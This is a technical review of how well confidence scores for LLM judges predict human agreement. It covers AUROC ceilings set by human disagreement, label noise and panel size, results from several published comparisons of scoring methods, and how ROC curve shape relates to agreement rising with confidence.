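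If p is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the average gap is 1/6 and m is 0.75, so the ceiling is 0.5 + (1/6)/0.75 = 0.722. An AUROC of 0.70 on such data would be 90% of the way from chance (0.5) to the ceiling, though it looks mediocre on a scale that ends at 1.

The ceiling on AUROC depends on how much p, the probability that a human agrees with a verdict, varies between verdicts. If p is 0.95 for every verdict, the ceiling is only 0.5, because no verdict is more likely than another to get agreement.

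The ceiling also depends on what information the score may use. The formula assumes that the score uses only the item and the verdict. If each label comes from a known person, a score that accounts for that person's tastes could exceed the ceiling.

### How the number of people moves the ceiling

Suppose a judge produces two kinds of verdict. The first kind makes up 60% of verdicts, and each person agrees with any one of them with probability 0.9. The second kind makes up the other 40%, and the probability is 0.6. Two randomly chosen verdicts are of different kinds 48% of the time, and their agreement probabilities then differ by 0.3, so the average gap is 0.48 × 0.3 = 0.144. The mean agreement probability, m, is 0.78, which gives an AUROC ceiling of 0.710.

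If the majority of five independent people replaces the single label, the probability of agreement is 0.991 for the first kind of verdict and 0.683 for the second. The average gap is barely larger, at 0.148, but m rises to 0.868, so the denominator falls from 0.686 to 0.459. The ceiling becomes 0.823.

Collecting more labels has raised the AUROC of a perfect confidence score by 0.11 and the judge's accuracy from 78% to 87%, although neither the judge nor the confidence score has changed. The highest possible AUROC therefore differs between Chatbot Arena, which has one label per item, and TL;DR, which has several, even if the judge is equally good on both.

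Asking more people doesn't always raise the ceiling on the score. The table gives the ceiling for the same judge and for another whose less popular verdicts each have a 0.4 chance, instead of 0.6, that a person agrees with them.

| People per item | 60% at 0.9, 40% at 0.6 | 60% at 0.9, 40% at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.710 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 0.793 | 0.872 |
| 5 | 0.823 | 0.903 |
| 9 | 0.833 | 0.924 |
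| Towards infinity | 0.800 | 1 |

In the right-hand column, most people reject the less popular verdicts, so the majority vote of a large enough panel separates the two kinds completely. In the middle column, most people accept both kinds. As the panel grows, the majority rejects fewer verdicts, and almost all of those it rejects come from the 0.6 group. But 40% of the agreed verdicts also come from that group, and a perfect score gives them the same confidence as the rejected ones. These ties count as half, so the AUROC tends to 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8.

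Using the agreement rate doesn't remove the randomness of small panels either. When the rate comes from five people, the same perfect score for the 0.9 and 0.6 verdicts has a concordance index of 0.744, well below its AUROC of 0.823 against the majority. Two verdicts with the same p can get five votes and four votes by chance, and the concordance index is then lower if the score doesn't rank the first above the second.

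Dropping split panels has the opposite effect. With four people per item, 17% of these verdicts get two votes each way. If a coin toss decides them, the ceiling is 0.793, the same as with three people. If the researcher drops them, the ceiling rises to 0.860. The dropped items are mostly from the 0.6 group, and any score would have done worst on them, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how the score would perform on a full set of items.

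The size of the panel can change which of two confidence scores looks better. Suppose a judge's verdicts fall into three equally large groups, with chances of agreement of 0.95, 0.65 and 0.40. Score A ranks the 0.65 group above the 0.95 group, and score B ranks the 0.40 group above the 0.65 group, but both rankings are otherwise correct.

| Human label | Score A | Score B | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
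| One person | 0.625 | 0.650 | 0.775 |
| Majority of five | 0.734 | 0.622 | 0.856 |

Clémençon and colleagues' formula for excess ranking risk explains the reversal. Putting two verdicts in the wrong order adds risk in proportion to the gap between their chances of a positive label. When one person supplies the label, the gap is 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30 for A's mistake and 0.25 for B's. When the label is the majority of five people, the three chances become 0.999, 0.765 and 0.317, so the gap is 0.23 for A's mistake and 0.45 for B's. With majority labels, a score's result therefore depends more on separating verdicts on either side of an even split, and less on separating popular verdicts from very popular ones.

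### Mistakes in the labels

Some disagreement comes from carelessness instead of taste. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, show what happens if the chance of a mistake depends only on the true label. Let π be the share of recorded positives that are truly positive, and π′ the share of recorded negatives that are truly positive. Then

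$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{recorded}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (\pi-\pi')\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

For example, suppose people truly agree with 70% of verdicts but annotators record the wrong label 10% of the time. About 95% of the recorded agreements and 21% of the recorded rejections would then be true agreements. The difference is 0.75, so a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.72, and one of 0.70 as 0.65.

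Mistakes of this kind pull every score towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so they don't change which estimator is better. This holds even if annotators mislabel agreements more often than rejections. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) likewise finds that training on labels with unequal error rates still optimizes for the right ordering.

The formula doesn't cover errors that vary from item to item, but people are more likely to make mistakes on close calls. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) studies errors that vary between items but keep the items in the same order by their chance of a positive label. A score that orders items perfectly for the noisy labels then also does so for the clean ones. The ranking of two imperfect scores can still change, as in the comparison of A and B above, where a larger panel keeps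 the three groups in the same order but changes which score wins.

### Estimating the ceiling from a real panel

Nobody observes p directly. Putting a panel's observed agreement rates into the formula instead gives too high a ceiling, because chance differences between small panels look like real differences between verdicts. Suppose people agree with every verdict with probability 0.75, so the true ceiling is 0.5. With three votes per verdict, the observed rates range from 0 to 1, and the formula gives about 0.85.

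Ushio and colleagues put the standard deviation of this error at no more than 1/(2√k) for k votes per item, or 0.29 for three votes. Their method also needs one separate label for each item. It sorts the items by observed rate and fits a non-decreasing curve to the separate labels (isotonic regression). The curve's values then replace the observed rates in the formula. In the example, the separate label is unrelated to the votes, so with enough items the curve would be almost flat and the estimate close to 0.5.

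One can also estimate the ceiling from below by holding out one annotator and using the share of the others who agree with the verdict as the confidence score. If people vote independently, this score's expected AUROC against the held-out label can't exceed the ceiling for one person. With five people and the verdicts at 0.9 and 0.6, the expected AUROC would be 0.640, compared with the true ceiling of 0.710. A confidence estimator that beats four people at predicting a fifth may therefore still have room to improve.

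### What real panels show

Jung and colleagues checked whether the items their system declined to judge were also hard for people. They sampled 600 items from Chatbot Arena, collected three to five new labels for each, and calculated the share of people who chose the more popular answer. With a target agreement of 90%, this share averaged 0.815 on the items the system declined and 0.902 on the ones it judged, a highly significant difference. The declined items didn't differ significantly from the judged ones in the relative length of the two answers or in how many words the answers had in common.

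The share for the more popular answer can't fall below one half, so 0.815 reflects more disagreement than it might seem to. Three people choosing at random would average 0.75, and four or five would average 0.69. The groups still overlap a lot, with standard deviations of about 0.18 and 0.16, roughly twice the difference in averages. In the examples from TL;DR, the system judged the credit card summaries, on which people split 60 to 40, but declined to judge a pair on which 75% chose the same summary.

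This suggests that the confidence score partly tracks human disagreement. For some of the declined items, probably no judge, however strong, could have reliably predicted a person's choice.

Elangovan and colleagues found a similar link between a judge's errors and human disagreement. They used MNLI, a dataset in which five people label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet's most common answer over 20 runs matched the human majority on 89% of the items where all five agreed, 78% of those where four did and 61% of the rest.

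Yet the model seemed to do better than people on the most disputed items when agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On these items, alpha was 0.37 between the model and the human majority but 0.04 among the people. On the unanimous items, it was 0.83 for the model and 1 for people. Elangovan and colleagues concluded that noisy labels create the illusion that a judge approximates the majority. If two people disagree, a random third label can't make the agreement look worse, since it matches either one of them or neither.

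He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, asked how much of this apparent advantage would survive a fairer comparison. They reanalysed three software engineering datasets in which people and model judges rate items on five-point scales:

- 1,163 summaries of code, with three human ratings each for accuracy of content, conciseness and fluency
- 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to changes in code, with six raters judging how well each explains what changed and why
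- 124 pieces of Java code, with nine raters judging readability

The human label is usually the median rating, which hides a lot of disagreement. When rating commit messages on what changed, all six raters gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages, and their scores were at least two points apart on 45%. On why the change was made, those figures were 21% and 50%. For code summaries, all three ratings matched on 30% to 64% of the items, depending on the criterion and the programming language.

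On the disputed "why" ratings, He and colleagues found that GPT-4's alpha with the median of six raters was 0.63, while the raters' alpha with each other was 0.40. But the median varies less than any one person's ratings. When they held out each rater in turn and compared that person with the median of the other five, the human alpha was 0.57. GPT-4's lead shrank from 0.24 to 0.06 and was no longer significant. When they used three raters to pick the disputed messages and the other three to assess GPT-4, the lead was 0.03.

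Selecting items by human disagreement caused a different problem with the code summaries. On the summaries whose content ratings all differed, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while held-out people were close to zero. He and colleagues then put a human in the judge's place and selected the disputed items by the disagreement between the other two raters. This human "judge" also seemed to outperform the raters, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same items was only 0.26 and 0.30. Choosing items because certain people disagree on them makes those people look bad at agreeing, and makes anyone who took no part in the selection look better.

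Over all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the held-out human in all nine comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.30. Newer models didn't close the gap. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each agreed with the median more closely than the original judge did in at most four of the nine.

Other researchers avoid a pooled label by asking whether a model could take one person's place on the panel. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced a statistical test for this that requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement by repeatedly drawing a few human labels for each item, swapping one for the model's label, and checking whether agreement within the panel meaningfully worsens. Models passed in about half of the real-world set-ups. Both tests assess only the model's verdicts, not its confidence scores.

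Selecting items by human disagreement also affects AUROC, though He and colleagues didn't study confidence scores. In the earlier example with verdicts at 0.9 and 0.6, if the label is the majority of five, a perfect score has an AUROC of 0.823 over all items and 0.959 on the unanimous ones. On items where the panel splits three to two, its AUROC is only 0.595, because the majority could easily have gone the other way. A researcher who reported AUROC separately for each level of consensus would find that the score did much worse on disputed items, although no other score could have done better there.

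## How well do existing confidence scores order judgements?

Label probability, the score that takes the least compute, mostly reaches an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.80. On chatbot conversations it is usually around 0.7, so if we pair a verdict that humans agree with and one they reject, the rejected verdict gets the higher score about three times in ten. More elaborate scores tend to raise the AUROC by a few hundredths, and the confidence a model states often does no better than chance. Most published values come from small open-weight models or from models that their developers have since replaced.

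### The first measurements

Jung and colleagues made the earliest of these comparisons in 2024, using AlpacaEval and TL;DR, with the majority's choice as the human label. The table gives AUROC, with the expected calibration error (ECE) in brackets. ECE is the gap between average confidence and agreement rate within groups of verdicts with similar confidence, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. A lower ECE is better.

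| Judge | Data | Label probability | Stated confidence | Simulated Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | AlpacaEval | 0.642 (0.217) | 0.550 (0.215) | 0.723 (0.095) |
| GPT-4-turbo | TL;DR | 0.731 (0.196) | 0.548 (0.194) | 0.755 (0.039) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | AlpacaEval | 0.581 (0.293) | 0.505 (0.306) | 0.632 (0.058) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | TL;DR | 0.653 (0.228) | 0.607 (0.211) | 0.704 (0.043) |
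| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval | 0.457 (0.374) | 0.490 (0.414) | 0.632 (0.075) |
| Mistral-7B | TL;DR | 0.613 (0.306) | 0.578 (0.335) | 0.654 (0.103) |

Simulated Annotators did best in every row, but it improved calibration much more than it improved the ordering of judgements. For GPT-4-turbo on TL;DR, it cut the calibration error by four fifths but raised AUROC by only 0.024. It also changed some verdicts, which raised Mistral-7B's agreement rate on AlpacaEval from 62% to 68%, so the AUROC values in that row aren't strictly comparable.

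To test whether the gain came from imitating real people, Jung and colleagues kept the example comparisons in GPT-4-turbo's prompts but replaced the annotators' choices with random labels. AUROC on AlpacaEval was still 0.705, so random labels accounted for 0.063 of the 0.081 gain over label probability, and the annotators' real choices added only 0.018. On TL;DR, the gain was much smaller, and random labels gave an AUROC of 0.734, which accounted for only 0.003 of it.

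Calibration improved with random labels on both datasets, from 0.217 to 0.113 on AlpacaEval and from 0.196 to 0.079 on TL;DR. This is probably because the average stays high only if the judge gives the same verdict across five prompts with different misleading examples.

Imitating individuals was hardly better than imitating the majority. When the examples carried one person's choice instead of the majority's, AUROC rose from 0.718 to 0.723 on AlpacaEval and stayed at 0.755 on TL;DR.

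Jung and colleagues also tried scores that need more compute with Mistral-7B, each based on 20 chains of reasoning per item. Averaging the label probability over all 20 gave an AUROC of 0.527 on AlpacaEval and 0.637 on TL;DR. *Semantic entropy*, which groups the chains by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups, gave 0.572 and 0.650. The TL;DR result is close to that of Simulated Annotators. Counting the groups gave 0.513 and 0.545, and measuring how many words the chains shared gave 0.478 and 0.520.

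### Running the judge in both orders

Badshah and colleagues tested four open-weight judges on three datasets, using 2,000 items without ties from each. The datasets were MT-Bench, which tests chat assistants over one or more turns; RewardBench, which collects preference pairs from many sources; and Chatbot Arena. They compared label probability, stated confidence, their own Bidirectional Preference Entropy and Swap-and-Aggregate, an older method that also runs the judge with the answers in both orders but records only whether the two verdicts agree. ECE is again in brackets.

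| Judge | Data | Label probability | Stated confidence | Swap-and-Aggregate | Bidirectional Preference Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MT-Bench | 0.658 (0.239) | 0.497 (0.146) | 0.656 (0.193) | 0.685 (0.143) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench | 0.727 (0.210) | 0.496 (0.128) | 0.673 (0.152) | 0.744 (0.104) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chatbot Arena | 0.709 (0.218) | 0.477 (0.129) | 0.695 (0.171) | 0.711 (0.138) |
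| Qwen2.5-14B | MT-Bench | 0.704 (0.234) | 0.450 (0.114) | 0.679 (0.204) | 0.777 (0.174) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | RewardBench | 0.739 (0.140) | 0.502 (0.090) | 0.704 (0.113) | 0.809 (0.103) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chatbot Arena | 0.697 (0.207) | 0.476 (0.114) | 0.680 (0.177) | 0.744 (0.169) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MT-Bench | 0.706 (0.198) | 0.457 (0.189) | 0.706 (0.183) | 0.729 (0.172) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RewardBench | 0.799 (0.107) | 0.477 (0.213) | 0.768 (0.090) | 0.822 (0.071) |
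| Qwen2.5-32B | Chatbot Arena | 0.732 (0.201) | 0.483 (0.201) | 0.716 (0.174) | 0.742 (0.151) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MT-Bench | 0.741 (0.185) | 0.484 (0.096) | 0.717 (0.169) | 0.744 (0.145) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | RewardBench | 0.752 (0.092) | 0.485 (0.059) | 0.726 (0.082) | 0.761 (0.062) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Chatbot Arena | 0.735 (0.138) | 0.472 (0.073) | 0.720 (0.129) | 0.736 (0.112) |

Bidirectional Preference Entropy has the highest AUROC in all twelve rows, but the size of its lead depends on the judge. With Qwen2.5-14B it beats label probability by 0.047 to 0.073. With the other judges the lead is at most 0.027, and with Llama-3.1-70B it never exceeds 0.009. Differences in position bias may explain this, because a second run adds little when a judge's answers hardly depend on order.

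The comparison with Swap-and-Aggregate is cleaner, because the two methods use the same pair of runs and return the same verdicts. Keeping the probabilities instead of reducing each run to a vote raised AUROC by 0.016 to 0.105.

An appendix adds two harder settings: JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which compares harmful and safe responses. It also adds a specialised judge, Skywork-Critic, which is a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned to compare answers.

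| Judge | Data | Label probability | Stated confidence | Swap-and-Aggregate | Bidirectional Preference Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | JudgeBench | 0.559 (0.335) | 0.464 (0.236) | 0.589 (0.292) | 0.583 (0.174) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | JudgeBench | 0.575 (0.367) | 0.430 (0.210) | 0.581 (0.292) | 0.597 (0.232) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.671 (0.268) | 0.547 (0.149) | 0.641 (0.194) | 0.648 (0.136) |
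| Qwen2.5-14B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.688 (0.261) | 0.582 (0.084) | 0.684 (0.210) | 0.689 (0.150) |
| Skywork-Critic | MT-Bench | 0.706 (0.161) | 0.500 (0.271) | 0.696 (0.152) | 0.710 (0.139) |
| Skywork-Critic | RewardBench | 0.816 (0.059) | 0.500 (0.384) | 0.780 (0.049) | 0.795 (0.039) |
| Skywork-Critic | Chatbot Arena | 0.711 (0.175) | 0.500 (0.259) | 0.699 (0.166) | 0.703 (0.151) |

Here label probability, which comes from a single run, orders the verdicts better than Bidirectional Preference Entropy in three of the seven rows. Yet Bidirectional Preference Entropy has the lower calibration error in all 19 rows of the two tables, partly because of how it is computed. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders can never give a higher confidence than the mean of the two separate confidences, so it always counteracts overconfidence. It improves the ordering of verdicts only if the verdicts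 whose confidence it lowers are the ones people tend to reject.

The same choice arises with a panel of several judges. One of the baselines in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) calculates each judge's uncertainty and then averages over the panel. If one judge gives answer A a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.05, this baseline treats the panel as nearly certain, whereas averaging the probabilities first would give 0.50, where uncertainty is highest.

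### The data matter more than the size of the judge

Jin and colleagues also measured label probability on Chatbot Arena, which provides a check on these results. With Qwen2.5-32B, they got an AUROC of 0.729, and Badshah and colleagues got 0.732. The two studies used slightly different versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, which scored 0.746 and 0.735.

Larger judges did somewhat better in Jin and colleagues' tests. On Chatbot Arena, the AUROC of label probability rose from about 0.66 for the two smallest judges to 0.754 for Qwen2.5-72B. But for Qwen2.5-72B it was only 0.627 on TL;DR, 0.599 on AlpacaEval and 0.554 on HH-RLHF. Changing the dataset therefore changed AUROC by up to 0.20, about twice as much as replacing the smallest judges with the largest.

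| Judge | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.580 | 0.526 | 0.665 | 0.581 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.557 | 0.529 | 0.662 | 0.589 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.585 | 0.548 | 0.729 | 0.592 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.599 | 0.551 | 0.746 | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.599 | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.627 |

Some of the variation may come from the annotators rather than the judges, since disagreement among annotators limits the AUROC any score can reach. None of these studies estimated that limit, so it is unclear how far a value like 0.554 could be improved.

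The same judge, confidence score and dataset can give different AUROCs in different papers. The AUROC of Mistral-7B's label probability on AlpacaEval is 0.457 in Jung and colleagues' table and 0.580 in Jin and colleagues'. The items, the prompts or the version of the model must have differed.

### Simulated Annotators in later tests

The results of the three studies differ most for Simulated Annotators. The table shows how much higher or lower its AUROC was than that of label probability from the same judge.

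| Study | Data | Judges | Difference in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | AlpacaEval | 3 | +0.051 to +0.175 |
| Jung and colleagues | TL;DR | 3 | +0.024 to +0.051 |
| Jin and colleagues | HH-RLHF | 5 | +0.074 to +0.103 |
| Jin and colleagues | AlpacaEval | 5 | +0.002 to +0.033 |
| Jin and colleagues | TL;DR | 5 | +0.004 to +0.020 |
| Jin and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 5 | −0.010 to +0.012 |
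| Badshah and colleagues | MT-Bench, RewardBench, Chatbot Arena | 2 | −0.112 to −0.038 |

The losses in the last row probably arose because Badshah and colleagues counted votes instead of averaging probabilities. Their comparison of Swap-and-Aggregate with Bidirectional Preference Entropy shows that reducing probabilities to votes can cause a loss of up to 0.105, about as much as the largest loss here. Their vote-counting version still had a lower calibration error than label probability in all six tests, even where it ordered judgements worse.

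On HH-RLHF, the examples themselves seem to help. Jin and colleagues also tested a score based on a single prompt with one annotator's examples. With Llama3-70B, this raised AUROC from 0.551 to 0.637, and using five annotators raised it only slightly further, to 0.654. With Mistral-7B, one annotator's examples worked better than five annotators' (0.620 against 0.600). The examples may show the judge how this dataset's annotators weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, which the instructions don't specify. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers to all kinds of questions, neither version made much difference.

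### Stated confidence

Confidence scores that judges stated themselves ordered judgements least well in most of these tests. For Badshah and colleagues' four main judges, AUROC was below 0.5 in eleven of twelve cases and 0.502 in the other.

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error (ECE) of the four scores in seven of the twelve cases, although Badshah and colleagues write that Bidirectional Preference Entropy had the better calibration in most settings. With Llama-3.1-70B on RewardBench, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.059 and an AUROC of 0.485. A judge can get a low ECE and an AUROC near 0.5 by giving nearly every verdict a confidence close to its overall agreement rate, which was 87% in this case.

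Skywork-Critic's AUROC is exactly 0.500 on all three datasets, and its calibration error equals its agreement rate minus 0.5 each time, to within rounding (on MT-Bench, the error is 0.271 and the agreement rate is 0.771). Both would happen if every verdict had a confidence of 0.5. The fine-tuned model probably gave no usable number, and the evaluation code filled in a default.

Jin and colleagues found stated confidence far more useful. On Chatbot Arena it reached 0.650 with Mistral-7B and 0.647 with Llama3-8B, and it came within 0.02 of label probability on all four datasets. Badshah and colleagues got 0.472 to 0.483 on Chatbot Arena, but their judges were mostly larger, so the judges' ability is unlikely to explain the difference. One possible explanation is the wording of the request for confidence.

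A coarse confidence scale can separate clear cases from the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a model judged which of two stories was more similar to a reference story and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. When its confidence was 2 or 3, it agreed with people no more often than chance. When its confidence was 5 and the human annotator was also confident, they agreed about 95% of the time or more. But the model gave most items a 5, so its confidence couldn't order those items.

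Controlled tests avoid the uncertainty in human labels. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) reports a test in which a frontier model judged dice whose true bias and expected level of disagreement the researchers knew exactly. The model's stated confidence did not predict how far its judgements were from the truth.

### Agreement between repeated runs

Badshah and colleagues also ran two judges five times per item and used the share of agreeing runs as the confidence score. AUROC was at or below chance in five of six tests. With Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.413 on MT-Bench and 0.446 on Chatbot Arena, so unanimous verdicts were, if anything, less likely than split ones to match human judgements.

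These figures call for some caution because Qwen2.5-7B's agreement with people on MT-Bench also rose, from 73% of items in a single run to 84% by majority vote. The majority of five sampled one-letter verdicts should usually be the same letter as a single run gives, so the two set-ups probably differed in some other way, such as whether the judge wrote out its reasoning.

Confidence scores show the same weakness on exam questions, where the label is correctness rather than human agreement. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, with 50 answers per question in each run. Self-agreement always correlated positively with whether the majority answer was correct, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59.

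On the science questions it was lowest for GPT-4.1, the strongest of the three models in the main study. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, and in nearly half of those cases the majority answer was wrong. A smaller, exploratory test of three newer Claude models, including Opus 4.7, showed similar overconfidence. If a model nearly always gives the same answer, most of its scores bunch together at the top, and more runs won't spread them out much. Judges that rarely change their verdict would have the same problem.

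### Ratings on a scale

All the AUROC values so far concern a choice between two answers. *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment* (Ehara, 2026) studied judges that rate how difficult an English sentence is for learners, on a six-level scale from A1 to C2. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B rated 10,004 sentences that two experts had also rated. Any difference from the expert's rating counted as a disagreement, whether it was one level or five.

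Ehara's score doesn't use the judge's probabilities, so it also works for ratings saved without them. A separate, much smaller language model turns each sentence into a vector. The method then averages the vectors at each of the two levels the judge assigned most often, and the line from one average to the other serves as a scale of difficulty. A sentence gets a low score if its position along this line fits the level the judge gave it poorly compared with other sentences.

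| Judge | Expert | Label probability | Ehara's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | A | 0.561 | 0.606 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | B | 0.558 | 0.547 |
| Qwen3-235B | A | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| Qwen3-235B | B | 0.539 | 0.537 |

The new score orders the ratings better than label probability for expert A and slightly worse for expert B. Ehara tried eleven models for producing the vectors, and the method did not beat label probability for expert B with any of them, on either judge. The paper's general claim of a higher AUC holds in all four rows only for the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to the cases at the top of the list. With GPT-OSS-120B, the 20 ratings that the method marked as most doubtful all differed from the expert's, whichever expert Ehara used.

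A variant that draws the line from all the levels instead of the two most common scored between 0.424 and 0.482, always below chance. Reversing its order would have given 0.573 and 0.576 for expert B, better than any score in the table for that expert. So it is unclear whether a poor fit with the line reliably indicates a doubtful rating.

Label probability was also weak here, at 0.54 to 0.57, although these two judges are newer and larger than those that reached 0.75 on Chatbot Arena. Choosing the exact level on a six-point scale is a different task from choosing the better of two answers.

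### Current frontier judges

The best label probabilities in these studies come from models that return token probabilities, which newer commercial models increasingly don't. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned them but Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro did not. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and for at most five candidate tokens instead of the earlier 20. Bidirectional Preference Entropy needs these probabilities, and so does Simulated Annotators as Jung and colleagues define it, so neither method works unchanged on a model that doesn't return them.

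Hsiao therefore concentrated on stated confidence, and tested ten commercial models on judging whether a text was faithful to its source. With an ordinary prompt, their calibration errors ranged from 8.0% to 17.7%. Hsiao then revised the prompt to warn each model that it had been overconfident in the past and to instruct it to argue for both answers before deciding. The error fell for all ten models, to between 3.3% and 13.5%. Newer models weren't consistently better calibrated. With the revised prompt, GPT-5.4 had an error of 9.1%, while the much older GPT-4o had 4.1%.

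Hsiao also used Kendall's tau to compare each judge's probability that a summary was good with experts' ratings. For stated confidence, this correlation improved steadily from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. But it measures how well a judge ranks summaries by quality, whereas AUROC for a confidence score measures how well the score ranks verdicts by human agreement. For example, summaries with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 are at opposite ends of the quality ranking, but the judge is equally confident in its verdicts of "good" and "bad". The correlation can therefore improve without helping a user choose which verdicts to pass on to a person.

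Radharapu and colleagues also use calibration, which is not a substitute for AUROC, to compare confidence methods for judges that reason before answering. They describe model judges in general as overconfident.

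## Does a good score mean that agreement rises with confidence?

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that people agree more often with a judge's more confident verdicts. AUROC averages over all pairs of agreed and rejected verdicts, so a confidence score can have a high AUROC and still be highest for verdicts that people reject. Conversely, agreement can rise steadily with confidence, but so slowly that AUROC stays close to 0.5.

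"Agreement rises with confidence" can mean two things. The first, *monotonicity by level*, is that people agree with verdicts at a confidence of 0.9 at least as often as with those at 0.8, and so on down the scale. The second, *monotonicity*, is that the agreement rate among all verdicts at 0.9 or above is at least as high as the rate among all verdicts at 0.8 or above. Jung and colleagues assume the second when they choose a threshold, because their users keep every verdict above it.

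Jin and colleagues plot the agreement rate within each band of confidence in one figure, with GPT-4 as the judge, and the agreement rate above each confidence threshold in another, with Llama3-8B as the judge on Chatbot Arena. With Simulated Annotators, agreement does not rise consistently from band to band in the first figure, or as the threshold increases in the second.

### Two slopes on the ROC curve

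The ROC curve contains both properties. As the threshold comes down, each confidence level adds a step whose slope is the share of all agreed verdicts at that level divided by the share of all rejected ones there. With $n_1$ agreed and $n_0$ rejected verdicts in total,

$$\text{odds of agreement at one level} = \frac{n_1}{n_0} \times \text{slope of the curve at that level}$$

The odds are the number of agreed verdicts for each rejected one, so they rise and fall with the agreement rate. This means the agreement rate never falls as confidence rises if and only if each step of the ROC curve is at least as steep as the step to its right, which makes the curve *concave*. Gneiting and Vogel (2018) proved this equivalence for both continuous and discrete scores in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*.

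For the agreement rate above a threshold λ, the relevant slope is that of a straight line from the bottom left corner to the point on the curve:

$$\text{odds of agreement above } \lambda = \frac{n_1}{n_0} \times \frac{\text{share of agreed verdicts kept}}{\text{share of rejected verdicts kept}}$$

Monotonicity holds exactly when this line never gets steeper as the threshold comes down.

The two slopes can differ widely at the same point. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, give a medical example with invented blood sugar readings, in a population where 10% of people have diabetes. At a cutoff of 98 mg/dL, the test detects 60% of people with diabetes and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The line from the corner to that point on the curve has a slope of 12, so someone with a reading of 98 or more has a 57% chance of having diabetes. The curve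 itself has a slope of only 2.68 there, so someone with a reading of exactly 98 has a 23% chance. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh note that medical authors have long confused the two slopes. The same confusion would lead a user who sees 90% agreement above a threshold to expect a 90% chance of agreement with a verdict that only just reaches it.

Monotonicity by level implies monotonicity. Lowering the threshold adds verdicts whose agreement rate is no higher than that of any level already kept, so the average can't rise. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a judge gives 40 verdicts high confidence, 30 medium and 30 low, and people agree with 95%, 60% and 70% of them respectively. Monotonicity by level fails because the low group has a higher agreement rate than the medium one. But as the threshold comes down, the agreement rate for all verdicts kept still falls, from 95% to 80% to 77%, because the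 large high-confidence group keeps the average above the low group's 70%.

Statisticians have names for these conditions and for a weaker one that is useful here. Each condition in the table implies the one below it.

| Property of the agreement rate | Shape of the ROC curve | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Never falls from one confidence level to the next higher one | Concave | Likelihood ratio order |
| Never falls as the threshold rises | Line from the corner never gets steeper as the threshold comes down | Uniform stochastic order |
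| Is at least the overall rate at every threshold | Never below the diagonal | Usual stochastic order |

*Estimation of a Likelihood Ratio Ordered Family of Distributions* (2020) links the first ordering to concavity, and *Nonparametric goodness-of-fit tests for uniform stochastic ordering* (2018) covers the second. A curve that meets even the weakest of the three conditions has an AUROC of at least 0.5, but an AUROC above 0.5 does not guarantee any of them.

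### A good AUROC with the worst verdicts on top

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts. People reject the five most confident, agree with the next 80 and reject the last 15. Each verdict they agree with ranks above 15 of the 20 they reject, so AUROC is 0.75, about the same as the best AUROC for label probabilities on Chatbot Arena.

| Verdicts kept | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0% |
| Top 10 | 50% |
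| Top 25 | 80% |
| Top 50 | 90% |
| Top 85 | 94% |
| All 100 | 80% |

A user who keeps the 85 most confident verdicts gets good agreement with humans. Raising the threshold further steadily lowers agreement, and keeping fewer than 25 verdicts gives lower agreement than using no threshold.

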